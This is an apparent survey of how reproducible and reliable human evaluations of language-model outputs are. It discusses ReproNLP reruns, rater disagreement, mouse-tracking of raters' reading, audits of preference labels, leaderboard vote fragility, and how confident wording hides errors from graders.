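*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) calls a CV* up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. It bases these bands on earlier reproductions, so a "good" CV* is good for this field but may not be good enough for choosing between two models. For comparison, *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) cites typical values below 10% for laboratory tests of enzymes and 20% to 50% for tests on cells and living animals. It also warns that two scores give a less reliable estimate than three or more, yet many reproductions have only two.

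### Why rankings can hold while scores move

The readability experiment had a medium CV*, but its ranking did not change. The new raters were stricter with all three kinds of text. Scores fell from 4.95 to 4.38 for text written by people, from 4.71 to 3.85 for the new program, and from 4.08 to 3.14 for an older program. The ranking would have changed only if the drop in a higher score had exceeded the drop in a lower one by more than the original gap between them.

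When two systems have similar scores, a small change in the ratings can reverse their order. In a comparison of two summarizing programs, raters ranked the better summary 1 and the other 2, so a lower average is better. The original averages were 1.38 and 1.57. One new lab got 1.27 and 1.33, in the same order, but another got 1.49 and 1.46, which reversed it. Each lab had only four raters and at most 67 items, so chance alone could explain the reversal.

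The table shows the six experiments that labs repeated for ReproNLP 2025. The last column gives how many pairs of systems stayed in the same order.

| What raters judged | Raters in each study | Possible answers | Mean CV* | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How informative a summary is | 7, 7 | Best, worst, neither | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase is closer in meaning | Unknown, 120, 120 | A or B | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both reruns |
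| Readability of questions and answers | 5, 5 | 1 to 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a restyled sentence keeps its meaning | 6, 6 | 0 to 100 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of a summary | 4, 4, 4 | First or second | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether a definition contains an error | 2, 2 | Yes or no | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

Results can change a lot even with a medium CV*. In the evaluation of restyled sentences, one program scored highest in the original study, with 90 out of 100, and lowest in the rerun, with 46.

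From 2023 to 2025, ReproNLP covered 26 experiments. By the bands above, eight had a good mean CV*, 13 a medium one and five a poor one. Rankings held up less well in earlier reproductions, from 2020 to 2022. Belz and colleagues found that none of those studies ranked the systems in the same order as the original on every quality the raters judged, although the order held on three individual qualities.

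### Two extremes: factual errors and paraphrases

The experiment with the highest CV* in 2025 concerned factual truth, which might seem the least subjective of the six. August and colleagues (2022) compared three programs that write definitions of scientific terms. Two trained raters, one of them an author of the paper, marked whether each of 300 definitions contained an error. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0033-05*, gave the same definitions to two doctoral students in psychology, who could search the web when unsure. The table shows the share of definitions in which both raters found an error.

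| Program | Original raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The original raters found four times as many faulty definitions from the worst program as from the best. The new raters found almost no difference between the programs, and the one that had been best came last. When Florescu and colleagues counted a definition as faulty if at least one rater objected, the three programs' fault rates were 38%, 52% and 86% with the original raters and 78% each with the new ones.

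Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.59 in the original study to 0.47 for whether there was an error, and from 0.55 to 0.13 for how serious the error was. Part of the problem was probably that the student raters had to decide for themselves what counts as an error. In a feedback form, they said they had trouble grading incomplete definitions and slight inaccuracies. They also worked faster than Florescu and colleagues had expected, taking about three hours instead of six, or 36 seconds per definition including any searches.

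Florescu and colleagues conclude that only experts should grade scientific definitions. They had two medical students grade the 174 medical definitions, with an alpha of 0.68, and two people trained in physics grade the 42 physics definitions, with an alpha of 0.79. The physics alpha is weak evidence of agreement because it depends on the only two definitions that both graders accepted. They both found an error in 39 of the others and disagreed on one. Florescu and colleagues also don't report how well the psychology students agreed on these subsets, or how the three programs ranked under the experts' grades. Experts may be the right choice, but this experiment doesn't show that they would have reproduced the original ranking.

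It also shows a weakness of CV*, which divides by the mean and so makes any quantity look less stable when it is rare. The mean CV* of 58.7 was calculated from the percentage of definitions with an error. Calculated from the percentage without an error, which contains the same information, it would be 42.7.

The paraphrase experiment, by contrast, gave almost the same results when two other labs repeated it. Crowdworkers saw a question and two programs' rewordings of it, and chose the rewording closer in meaning. A program's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The best program scored 58 in the original and 57 in both repeats, and the worst scored −39 in the original and −46 and −45 in the repeats. *ReproHum* (Arvan and Parde, 2025) got similar results even though it changed the recruitment website, added two countries and raised the pay.

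Individual raters were not much more consistent here than in the factual experiment. Arvan and Parde report a chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss's kappa) of 0.54, between the 0.47 and 0.59 found for factual errors. But 120 people gave 3,600 verdicts, so each person had little influence on the totals, whereas each person in the factual experiment supplied half the verdicts. The paraphrase programs also differed greatly in quality, except for the middle two, which were only six points apart in the original study. Their order held in both reruns, but a smaller study could easily have reversed it.

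### Which evaluations reproduce better

Belz and colleagues looked for properties that the more reproducible experiments had in common.

The clearest pattern is the number of raters. Of the 14 experiments with seven or more raters, 13 had a CV* under 23. Of the 11 with six or fewer, eight were above 25, and the three exceptions all came from a single paper in which three raters used a three-point scale. (One experiment fits neither group because it had four raters originally and 35 in a rerun.)

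The evidence for offering fewer response options is weaker. Of the nine experiments with a CV* under 11, seven (78%) gave raters only two or three possible answers. But so did 10 of the other 17 (59%), including the one on factual errors. With so few experiments, this difference could be due to chance.

Pairwise and other comparisons had a mean CV* of 16.35 across 11 experiments, while direct ratings had a mean of 23.06 across 10. A few very poor results for direct ratings account for the gap, and the median was higher for comparisons (20.5) than for direct ratings (18.2). The averages also mix experiments that were rerun once with experiments that were rerun twice, and Belz and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable.

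Comparisons also have a built-in advantage on this measure. If a new group of raters is stricter, direct ratings fall for every system and CV* rises, as happened with readability. In a comparison where one system wins whenever another loses, the average score stays the same however strict the raters are. This helps anyone who only wants to know which system is better, but it doesn't mean that people make fewer mistakes when they compare outputs.

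Simpler judgments, such as choosing the closer of two paraphrases, also tended to reproduce better than harder ones, such as checking a scientific definition. The two worst results, with CV* values of 85 and 150, came from experiments in which raters counted things in a text, such as contradicted facts or redundant passages. This may be partly because some of the things they counted were rare. In one experiment, the count of facts contradicted by the source data had a CV* of 85, while the count of facts supported by the data had a CV* of 12. If texts contain few contradictions, a change from 0.2 to 0.5 per text is enough to produce a CV* of about 85.

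The original researchers chose the number of raters, the format and the question together, often for the same reasons. A simple choice between two sentences suits crowdworkers, so such an experiment tends to have many raters, few options and an easy judgment. A study that needs careful fact-checking tends to have two raters, because more would be expensive. Three of the experiments asked about preserved meaning. The two that used comparisons had a CV* of 4 and 6, and the one that used a 0-to-100 slider had a CV* of 30. But the slider study had six raters, while the comparison studies had 120 and 180 in their reruns. Only experiments that assign raters to formats at random can separate these effects.

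ReproHum had planned to separate the effects of rater numbers, training and difficulty by selecting experiments that balanced combinations of the three. After the team excluded papers with missing information, too few remained to cover every combination.

### Ten raters on the same definitions

A second rerun of August and colleagues' study shows how much the results depend on which two people do the grading. This rerun graded the fluency of the same 300 definitions on a scale from 1 to 4. As in the original study, van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum*, had two people grade every definition. The paper's eight authors then also graded definitions, and two of them completed the full set, which made another rerun possible.

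| Program | Original raters | First new pair | Second new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.62 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.57 | 3.23 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 2.28 | 2.27 |

All three pairs of raters ranked the programs in the same order. The second new pair came within 0.1 of every original score, but the first new pair scored the two better programs about 0.6 lower. If van Miltenburg and colleagues had recruited the second new pair instead, they would have reported a nearly exact match.

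The size of the difference changed as well. The best and worst programs were 1.88 standard deviations apart in the original study, 0.88 apart for the first new pair and 1.72 apart for the second. Van Miltenburg and colleagues therefore say that their study's success depends on whether the aim is to reproduce the ranking, the scores or the size of the difference. They prefer the ranking, since researchers mainly want to know which technique works better. A developer deciding whether an improvement is worth its cost also needs to know the size of the difference.

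Among the ten raters, correlations between two people's scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.84. The rater who agreed least with the others had graded 90 of the definitions twice by mistake, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85, so this person was applying a consistent standard that the others did not share. The raters' comments suggest how standards can differ. When one program defined "etchplain" as "See etchplain", one rater considered this cheating and marked it down, while others gave it full marks because the sentence is fluent.

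The published CV* values for this rerun also depend on how the statistic was calculated. Van Miltenburg and colleagues did not shift the scale to start at zero, and their values average 13.7. Belz and colleagues did shift it, and got 20.5 from the same scores.

### Groups that agree internally but not with each other

A team can also settle on a standard that other teams don't share. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Common Law Annotations* by having six pairs of researchers each write grading guidelines for the same task. The title refers to common law, which develops through individual rulings and therefore differs between countries.

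Each pair started with the same one-sentence definitions of three qualities of a chatbot's reply: appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The two members graded 50 replies separately on a five-point scale, then discussed their disagreements in a recorded meeting. Two pairs repeated this with the same 50 replies, in a new order, until their kappa reached 0.7, and then moved on to new replies. The other four pairs got new replies after every meeting, and none reached 0.7.

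In the two pairs that reached the target, raters agreed more with their partners than with the other pair because the pairs judged different things, as the recordings and guidelines show. For information content, one pair graded how specific a reply was, while the other counted its sentences and checked whether it was correct. Of the other four pairs, two judged humanlikeness from the reply alone and two also considered the conversation before it, so a reply that merely repeated the user's words could get a high grade from the first two and a low grade from the others. Appropriateness caused less trouble because every pair took it to mean that the reply made sense in context.

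Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's guidelines to crowdworkers who had agreed well with that pair on a trial task. The table gives average kappas for the four pairs that always moved on to new replies.

| Quality | Workers with the same guidelines | Workers with different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

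Different guidelines reduced agreement most when the quality being rated was vaguest. But agreement was already low among workers who had the same guidelines, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

The two pairs that reached 0.7 had also just discussed those same 50 replies, so they could remember what they had decided about each one. Their agreement fell when they moved to new replies. A team that reports agreement should therefore measure it on replies it has never discussed, ideally with a second group that has only the written guidelines.

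The study is small, and every researcher who wrote guidelines was also one of its authors. In the fluency study, by contrast, the ranking held even though pairs of raters agreed only moderately.

### Language models as arbitrators

When an original study and its rerun disagree, a third human study could show which is unusual, but it costs as much as the others. Huidrom and Belz (2025) proposed using language models instead. They had several models repeat the grading from original evaluations that each had two reruns with contradictory results. The models' grades agreed strongly with each other and with one of the reruns, and disagreed strongly with the other. Huidrom and Belz conclude that models can serve as a check if their grades agree with each other and clearly match only one of the reruns.

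In 2025, ReproNLP applied the method with the original instructions and as many models per item as human raters. The models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the scientific definitions, the same ranking as the original raters' 16%, 33% and 67%. Belz and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result is closer to the truth, but stress that the new raters may have been an unusual pair rather than careless.

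For the restyled sentences, the check did not clearly support either the original study or the rerun. The models put 10 of 15 pairs of programs in the same order as the original study and 9 of 15 in the same order as the rerun. For the two summarizing programs, the models' order matched the original study and the first rerun, but the average ranks were only 0.02 apart, at 1.33 and 1.35. That gap is even smaller than the one in the rerun that produced the opposite order.

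Models and one group of people can also agree because they make the same mistake. The original raters of the scientific definitions scored both fluency and truth, and they found fewer errors in definitions from programs that wrote more fluently. Those programs may have been more accurate. But if fluency leads both people and models to rate a sentence as more truthful, they would agree because of how the definitions were written, whether or not they were accurate.

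*LLMs instead of Human Judges* (2025) compared grades from 11 language models with human grades in 20 datasets. Agreement varied a great deal with the property being judged and the raters' expertise, so the paper advises checking a model against human judgments before relying on it. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, similarly say that whether a model will grade well on a new task is hard to predict. Using a model to settle a dispute between human raters is therefore circular, because the model would have to be validated against the judgments in dispute.

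Today's models would probably check the definitions more accurately than models from 2025, but questions of fact are better settled by evidence. A specialist can compare each disputed definition with a textbook and record the reason for the verdict so that others can check it. There is no such reference for fluency or overall quality, and the only direct way to test what people think of them is to ask a larger panel.

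### How far the results apply to current models

Most of the systems in these experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and wrote short texts with obvious faults. One described the heart as the largest organ in the body, and another claimed that a chromosomal condition affects females and then that it affects only males. Current models rarely make mistakes this obvious, and their answers are much longer. The exact CV* values are therefore a poor guide to an evaluation of chatbots in 2026.

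The causes of failure are more likely to apply today. New raters will still be stricter or more lenient than the original ones, teams will still interpret vague terms differently, and a script can load the wrong model's answers as easily now as in 2020. The 2024 and 2025 papers that Mei and colleagues checked still omit most of what a second lab would need to repeat the evaluation.

Rankings are probably harder to reproduce today. The paraphrase and fluency rankings held because the systems were far apart in quality, and current models are often close together. Scales that worked for older systems can also fail to separate better ones. In the fluency study, over 80% of the best program's grades were 3 or 4 out of 4. If two modern models both get nearly all 4s, a small change in who grades can change which one ranks first.

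There is little direct evidence on current models. Belz and colleagues expected ReproNLP 2025 to be the last in its series, and the closest work from 2026, including the survey by Mei and colleagues, reviews papers instead of rerunning their evaluations. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from four decades and sorts their criticisms of evaluation into 22 concerns. It lists unstable rankings and flawed execution among the problems of human evaluation, and finds that institutional research checklists leave out many of these concerns.

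The biggest gap in this evidence is expert grading. ReproHum excluded evaluations that needed highly specialised raters or would have cost over $2,000, but developers increasingly rely on such evaluations, including GDPval. Experts may share clearer standards than crowdworkers, which would make results more likely to repeat, but their time is expensive, so each study tends to have few of them. The three psychiatrists' standards differed so much that a second panel of three could well have produced a different average.

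## Misread questions and unread text

Repeating an evaluation can show that two groups of raters grade differently, but not what either group understood. A rater may misread the user's question, misread the criterion or stop reading before the part of the answer that matters. Some questions also have two reasonable readings, so raters can disagree without misreading anything.

| What happens | Example | Resulting grade |
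|---|---|---|
| The rater misreads the question | A user asks which painkillers are not safe with alcohol, and the rater overlooks "not" | The rater prefers an answer that lists the safe ones |
| The rater misreads the criterion | The instructions ask which answer is more accurate, and the rater takes this to mean more detailed | The rater prefers a long answer with a wrong date to a short, correct one |
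| The rater stops reading early | The last step of a recipe says to roast a whole chicken for ten minutes | The rater gives the recipe 5 out of 5 |
| The question has two fair readings | After a chat about board games for a date, a user asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" | The rater prefers more board games, but the user wanted other activities |

In a dataset, these grades look the same as grades from a rater who read and understood everything. The rater who overlooked "not" may have judged carefully and picked the better of two lists of safe painkillers. If most raters overlook the same word, a majority vote repeats the mistake.

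When a question has two fair readings, the grade can depend more on which reading the grader accepts than on the answer. The news article *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that mathematicians checked 200 solutions that Google's Aletheia system had proposed to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. They found 63 (31.5%) technically correct under some interpretation of the problem, but only 13 (6.5%) correct under the intended one. Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs from everyday chatbot requests and found that two sensible readings played a part in about a fifth of them.

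Ambiguity explains only some of the errors crowdworkers make. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) randomly assigned 165 crowdworkers to text-labelling tasks from earlier research. They disagreed more on texts that had also divided other people or language models. But language models matched the original human coders better than the crowdworkers did, even on the tasks where those coders agreed most.

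### What mouse tracking shows

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents PreferRead, the most detailed record of how raters read. The dataset was collected from 300 crowdworkers. Each compared ten pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data and had to choose the more helpful answer in each pair. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

The screen showed a prompt (the user's question and any earlier conversation) above the two answers, with all the text blurred. Text came into focus only near the mouse pointer, so the pointer roughly followed the reader's eyes. The prompt averaged 84 words and each answer about 136. The researchers counted a word as covered if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

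On average, raters covered 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of the words in the answers. They returned to the prompt in 26.1% of comparisons, to the answer they rejected in 25.4% and to the answer they chose in 38.4%. Among raters who reread anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before submitting. Such a check would not reveal a strength that the rater had missed in the other answer.

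Raters seldom skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in answers they rejected. De Langis and colleagues think raters often recognise a poor answer early and stop reading. But the data would look much the same if some raters rejected an answer because they never reached its best part. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people for *OASST-ETC Dataset* and also found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected answers.

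Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often and read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). A difficult comparison could cause both the back-and-forth and the disagreement, so this doesn't show that rereading improves grades. Raters covered almost the same share of the words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%). This doesn't show that skipping text is harmless, because two raters who skip the same paragraph can easily agree. Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25.

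A rater can also look at a passage without understanding it. In one comparison, a user asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentioned mayonnaise and mustard, then remarked that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The rater lingered on this remark and chose that answer. The rater may have been amused, liked the idea of mustard, or lost track of the question. De Langis and colleagues did not test comprehension, so the reason cannot be determined from the recording.

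The coverage figures are only a rough measure of reading, so raters may have read some of the 41% of the prompt that was not covered. Readers pass quickly over short words such as "a" and "the", so these often fall below the 160-millisecond threshold. Raters can also read a word next to the pointer without moving the pointer onto it, or leave the pointer on a word while thinking about something else.

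Blurring the text also changes how people read. In a pilot study, some participants complained that it slowed them down, while others enjoyed it or felt more focused. Raters may have skipped more than usual because every line took effort to uncover, or less because they were concentrating. There was no comparison group that read ordinary text, so we can't tell which effect was larger. The answers were also short by today's standards, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items. If raters already skip the end of a 136-word answer, they may well skip more of a long report, but PreferRead did not test this.

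### Webcams and ordinary text

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) found a similar emphasis on the beginning of answers when the text was not blurred. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, they recorded crowdworkers' mouse movements and used the workers' webcams to estimate where they were looking. The workers asked chatbots questions about topics they had chosen, then scored one answer or compared two.

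Participants paid most attention to the early part of an answer. When answers were short, they usually reached the end and went back over the text. With longer answers, they spent more of their time near the beginning. Some read steadily to the end and others barely read the answer, though the paper doesn't report how many. Webcam estimates are too rough to show which words a person read. The study also can't show how often raters misread a question, because participants wrote their own questions.

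The workers had to summarise each conversation afterwards. Chang and colleagues first flagged people whose recordings showed they had looked at too little of the text, then read the summaries. They removed 24 of the 83 workers and 9.4% of the tasks because of weak or noncommittal summaries. The study had initially admitted only workers with the platform's "master" status, and later those with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% acceptance rate. A good record on a crowdsourcing site therefore does not guarantee that a person reads the answers.

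### One word with two meanings

Even raters who read an answer in full can grade something other than what the researchers intended. In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) repeated August and colleagues' test, in which two raters grade the fluency of 300 AI-written scientific definitions. One of the two raters in the repeat counted factual accuracy as part of fluency. August and colleagues had asked about accuracy separately, so they evidently meant something narrower by fluency.

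Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, compared with 0.63 in the original study. All three programs also got lower scores, though their ranking did not change. The rater's wider definition of fluency may explain some of this. Both raters also said stray punctuation had spoiled some otherwise fluent definitions. Li and colleagues did not have the original instructions for grading fluency, so they had to write their own examples. They learned how the rater had understood "fluency" only from the rater's feedback.

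Consistency checks would not have caught this, because a rater who always counts accuracy as part of fluency will pass a retest. Averages can also mislead. Suppose two raters grade a set of definitions from 1 to 4, and someone has already checked which definitions are true.

| Definitions | Rater who grades only fluency | Rater who also counts accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and true | 3.8 | 3.8 |
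| Smooth and false | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Clumsy and true | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Clumsy and false | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The rows in this invented example show that the two raters read the question differently. A researcher who looked only at the averages might conclude that the second rater is stricter and add 0.4 to all of that rater's grades. That would make the grades for true definitions too high and leave those for smooth, false ones too low. Comparing rows only works if some items would get different grades depending on how the rater reads the question. If every smooth definition is true and every clumsy one is false, nobody can tell whether the rater is grading smoothness or truth.

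Interviews can reveal a meaning that the researchers had not thought of. In Jafari and colleagues' study, for example, researchers learned from interviews why one of the psychiatrists gave nearly every answer a 2 for marking the limits of an AI. Written reasons are easier to collect from many raters, but a list of reasons to choose from can repeat the ambiguity of the original question. In PreferRead, raters explained their choice of the more helpful answer by picking from a list that began with "More Helpful". De Langis and colleagues found no statistically significant link between giving the same reason and choosing the same answer.

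Asking raters separately about an answer's qualities helps distinguish misreading from a difference in values. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human raters identified answer A as more cautious and answer B as more direct, but two preferred A overall and five preferred B. They had read the answers the same way on at least these two qualities, so the split probably reflects how much each rater valued caution and directness. From the overall votes alone, a researcher could not have ruled out that the two who preferred A had misread something.

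### Audits of individual grades

Another way to find bad grades is to judge individual items again. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, did this with the Anthropic data that PreferRead also used. They first compared the human choices with the scores of eight reward models. On 7.1% of pairs, no model's scores matched the human choice, and on another 18.7%, only one to three models' scores did.

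The team then sampled 160 pairs, spread evenly over four levels of agreement with the reward models, and had three people judge each pair and explain their verdicts. Unlike the original raters, these people could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Yeh and colleagues used the verdicts and explanations to identify six causes of unreliable labels. The table shows each cause's share in three kinds of problem case.

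| Cause | No reward model agreed, and the new raters overruled the original | The new raters found both responses bad | The new raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The best answer depends on the user's tastes | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Raters apply different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Raters apply different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses give harmful advice | 9% | 39% | 0% |
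| Both responses are false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The 64% covers only those pairs in the 7.1% group where the new raters also overruled the original choice. Even if they had overruled every choice in that group, the clear mistakes in it would make up only about 4.5% of the whole dataset. Mistakes outside the group would add to this figure, but the sample is too small for a reliable total.

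The reward models are also an imperfect filter. The training data for at least two of the eight included this dataset, so those models may have learned to reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones.

Some of the mistakes look obvious. A user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred the advice to talk to the dog and let it explain what it needs. The rejected answer suggested a dog bed and toys.

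The board-game question in the first table comes from this audit and is less clear. Yeh and colleagues quote the user as asking for "other activities" and say that the original rater wrongly preferred an answer about board games. In the full conversation, printed in an appendix, the user asks only for "others", and Yeh and colleagues concede there that this could mean more board games. The original choice may still have been wrong, because the chosen answer named no games and only offered to invent one. But auditors are human graders too, and here they described an ambiguous question as a clear one.

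Another user asked whether a dog whistle would get a reaction out of the neighbourhood dogs. The original rater chose an answer about "dog whistles" in politics over one that described the actual whistle. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to different criteria, since the political answer is irrelevant but wouldn't help anyone disturb the dogs. The rater may have reasoned that way, misread the question or clicked on the wrong answer, and the label would be the same in each case.

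*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied a more demanding kind of grading, in which raters highlight each error in a text and assign it to one of six categories. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test marked short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. The researchers then checked 108 of the crowdworkers' marks.

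| Verdict on the mark | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 45% |
| Partly correct | 4 | 4% |
| Real error, wrong category | 17 | 16% |
| Incorrect | 31 | 29% |
| Undecidable | 7 | 6% |

Raters found at least part of a real problem in 70 of the 108 cases (65%), so the 45% partly reflects confusion between categories. The authors split up the checking and judged each mark only once. They also checked only what raters had highlighted, so they could find false alarms but not errors the raters had missed. Language models did about as well. When the authors checked the models' marks in the same way, 49.5% were correct across this task and a second one.

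### Suspicious votes on a public leaderboard

A few odd votes can decide a close ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena for the ones that most affected the models' ranking. Removing two votes changed which model ranked first. In each of those votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

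Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News in 2026 that many influential votes may have been errors. In some cases, one answer seemed clearly better and the user chose the other, perhaps through a misclick or inattention. But the study's method doesn't measure how common such errors are, because it is designed to find the votes whose removal does the most damage, and these are easy to find when two models are nearly tied.

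Surge AI, which sells human grading and so has a commercial interest in the result, reports that it re-examined 500 votes from the same website (now called LMArena) and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as large. That example is convincing, but the 52% figure is hard to trust because Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes or who judged them. With two options and no ties, voters who tossed a coin would disagree with Surge AI about half the time, so a rate of 52% would mean that the real voters did no better than chance, unless Surge AI had picked unusually doubtful votes.

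No published study appears to have measured how often raters misread the user's question. Yeh and colleagues' category of clear mistakes doesn't separate misreading from carelessness or misclicks. PreferRead shows where the pointer went but not what the rater understood. Researchers could measure misreading directly by asking raters to restate the question in their own words and counting how often they get it wrong. They would have to ask after the rater has graded and without warning, since raters who expect the request would read more carefully than usual.

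### Inattention and outsourced grading

Attention checks mainly catch raters who do not read at all. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of online posts about well-being, included three hidden checks in each set of 30 posts. Each check told raters which label to choose, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two. As with the PluriHarms checks, a rater who skims could still pass. If there are three labels, someone who clicks at random will get at least two checks right about a quarter of the time.

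Raters can also hand the work to a chatbot. To prevent this, the same study prohibited AI use, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged participants who selected and copied text. These measures make cheating harder, but a rater can still photograph the screen.

The evidence on how often this happens concerns written answers rather than grades. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of them had noticed at least one AI-generated answer. The paper also cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions.

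These figures may not apply to grading. Clicking on A or B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters have less reason to use a chatbot, although reading two long answers is still work. Chatbot-made grades are also harder to detect. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-generated answers, 28 cited an AI-like writing style as a sign, but raters who only click leave no writing to check. The same number cited unusually fast completion, but raters who vote without reading also finish quickly.

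In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, and researchers openly showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. People who saw suggestions often adopted them, which moved their labels as a whole closer to the model's. These raters worked no faster but felt more confident.

The researchers then tested the model against the labels. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher on some categories when the labels came from people who had seen its suggestions than when they came from people working alone. Raters who secretly consult a chatbot could inflate scores in the same way. If a developer checks an automatic grader against those raters' grades, high agreement may only mean that similar models produced both sets of grades.

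## Experiments on how style and presentation mislead graders

An audit can show that a grade is wrong, but it seldom shows why. To test whether presentation affects grades, researchers can change how an answer is worded while keeping its facts the same. Suppose an answer dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1921 instead of 1919. Half the raters, chosen at random, see the date after the words "Historians agree that", and the rest see it after "I'm not sure, but I think". If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second mark the answer correct, the tone has changed some grades, because nothing else differed.

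In this example, raters who see the confident version make more mistakes, but agreement statistics would make them look more reliable. Two of them agree 82% of the time, compared with 52% for two raters who see the cautious version.

### Confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, knew of no earlier work on this question for AI answers. They had language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound uncertain, to sound authoritative, to use simple words as if to a child, or to use technical language. Crowdworkers then marked which types of error each answer contained, and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three authors graded a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers with an error, excluding refusals. An inconsistency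 is a misstatement of something in the user's request.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
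| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

In ordinary answers, the crowdworkers reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the authors did. They reported them more than half as often as the authors in uncertain answers and less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones. Technical language did not significantly change how many factual errors they reported.

The models wrote new answers under each instruction, so the facts could change along with the style. Uncertain answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the comparison depends on the authors' own error counts, which are rough. The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per style, and the authors knew what they were testing and could see the style as they graded. But the two groups' counts went in opposite directions, with the authors finding twice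 as many factual errors in authoritative answers as in uncertain ones and the crowdworkers finding less than a third as many.

Hosking and colleagues also tested which kinds of error a single overall score reflects. Crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 answers, and a separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less, and four rare types had no detectable effect. The study may understate the effect of factual errors because it relied on errors that crowdworkers had noticed. They agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale) than about refusals (0.94), and noisy marks make any effect look smaller.

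A newer experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), had people judge an AI partner's statements during a joint task and varied which statements were hedged. When researchers hedged only the wrong statements, acceptance of these fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct statements hardly changed. Hedging correct statements lowered people's rating of how likely those statements were to be correct from about 82 to 59 out of 100.

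More time may not help people resist a convincing explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the correlation between the time people spent checking a claim and their accuracy was only 0.10. Their confidence in wrong verdicts averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read models' standard explanations of multiple-choice answers overestimated how often the answers were right.

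### Planted errors and expert graders

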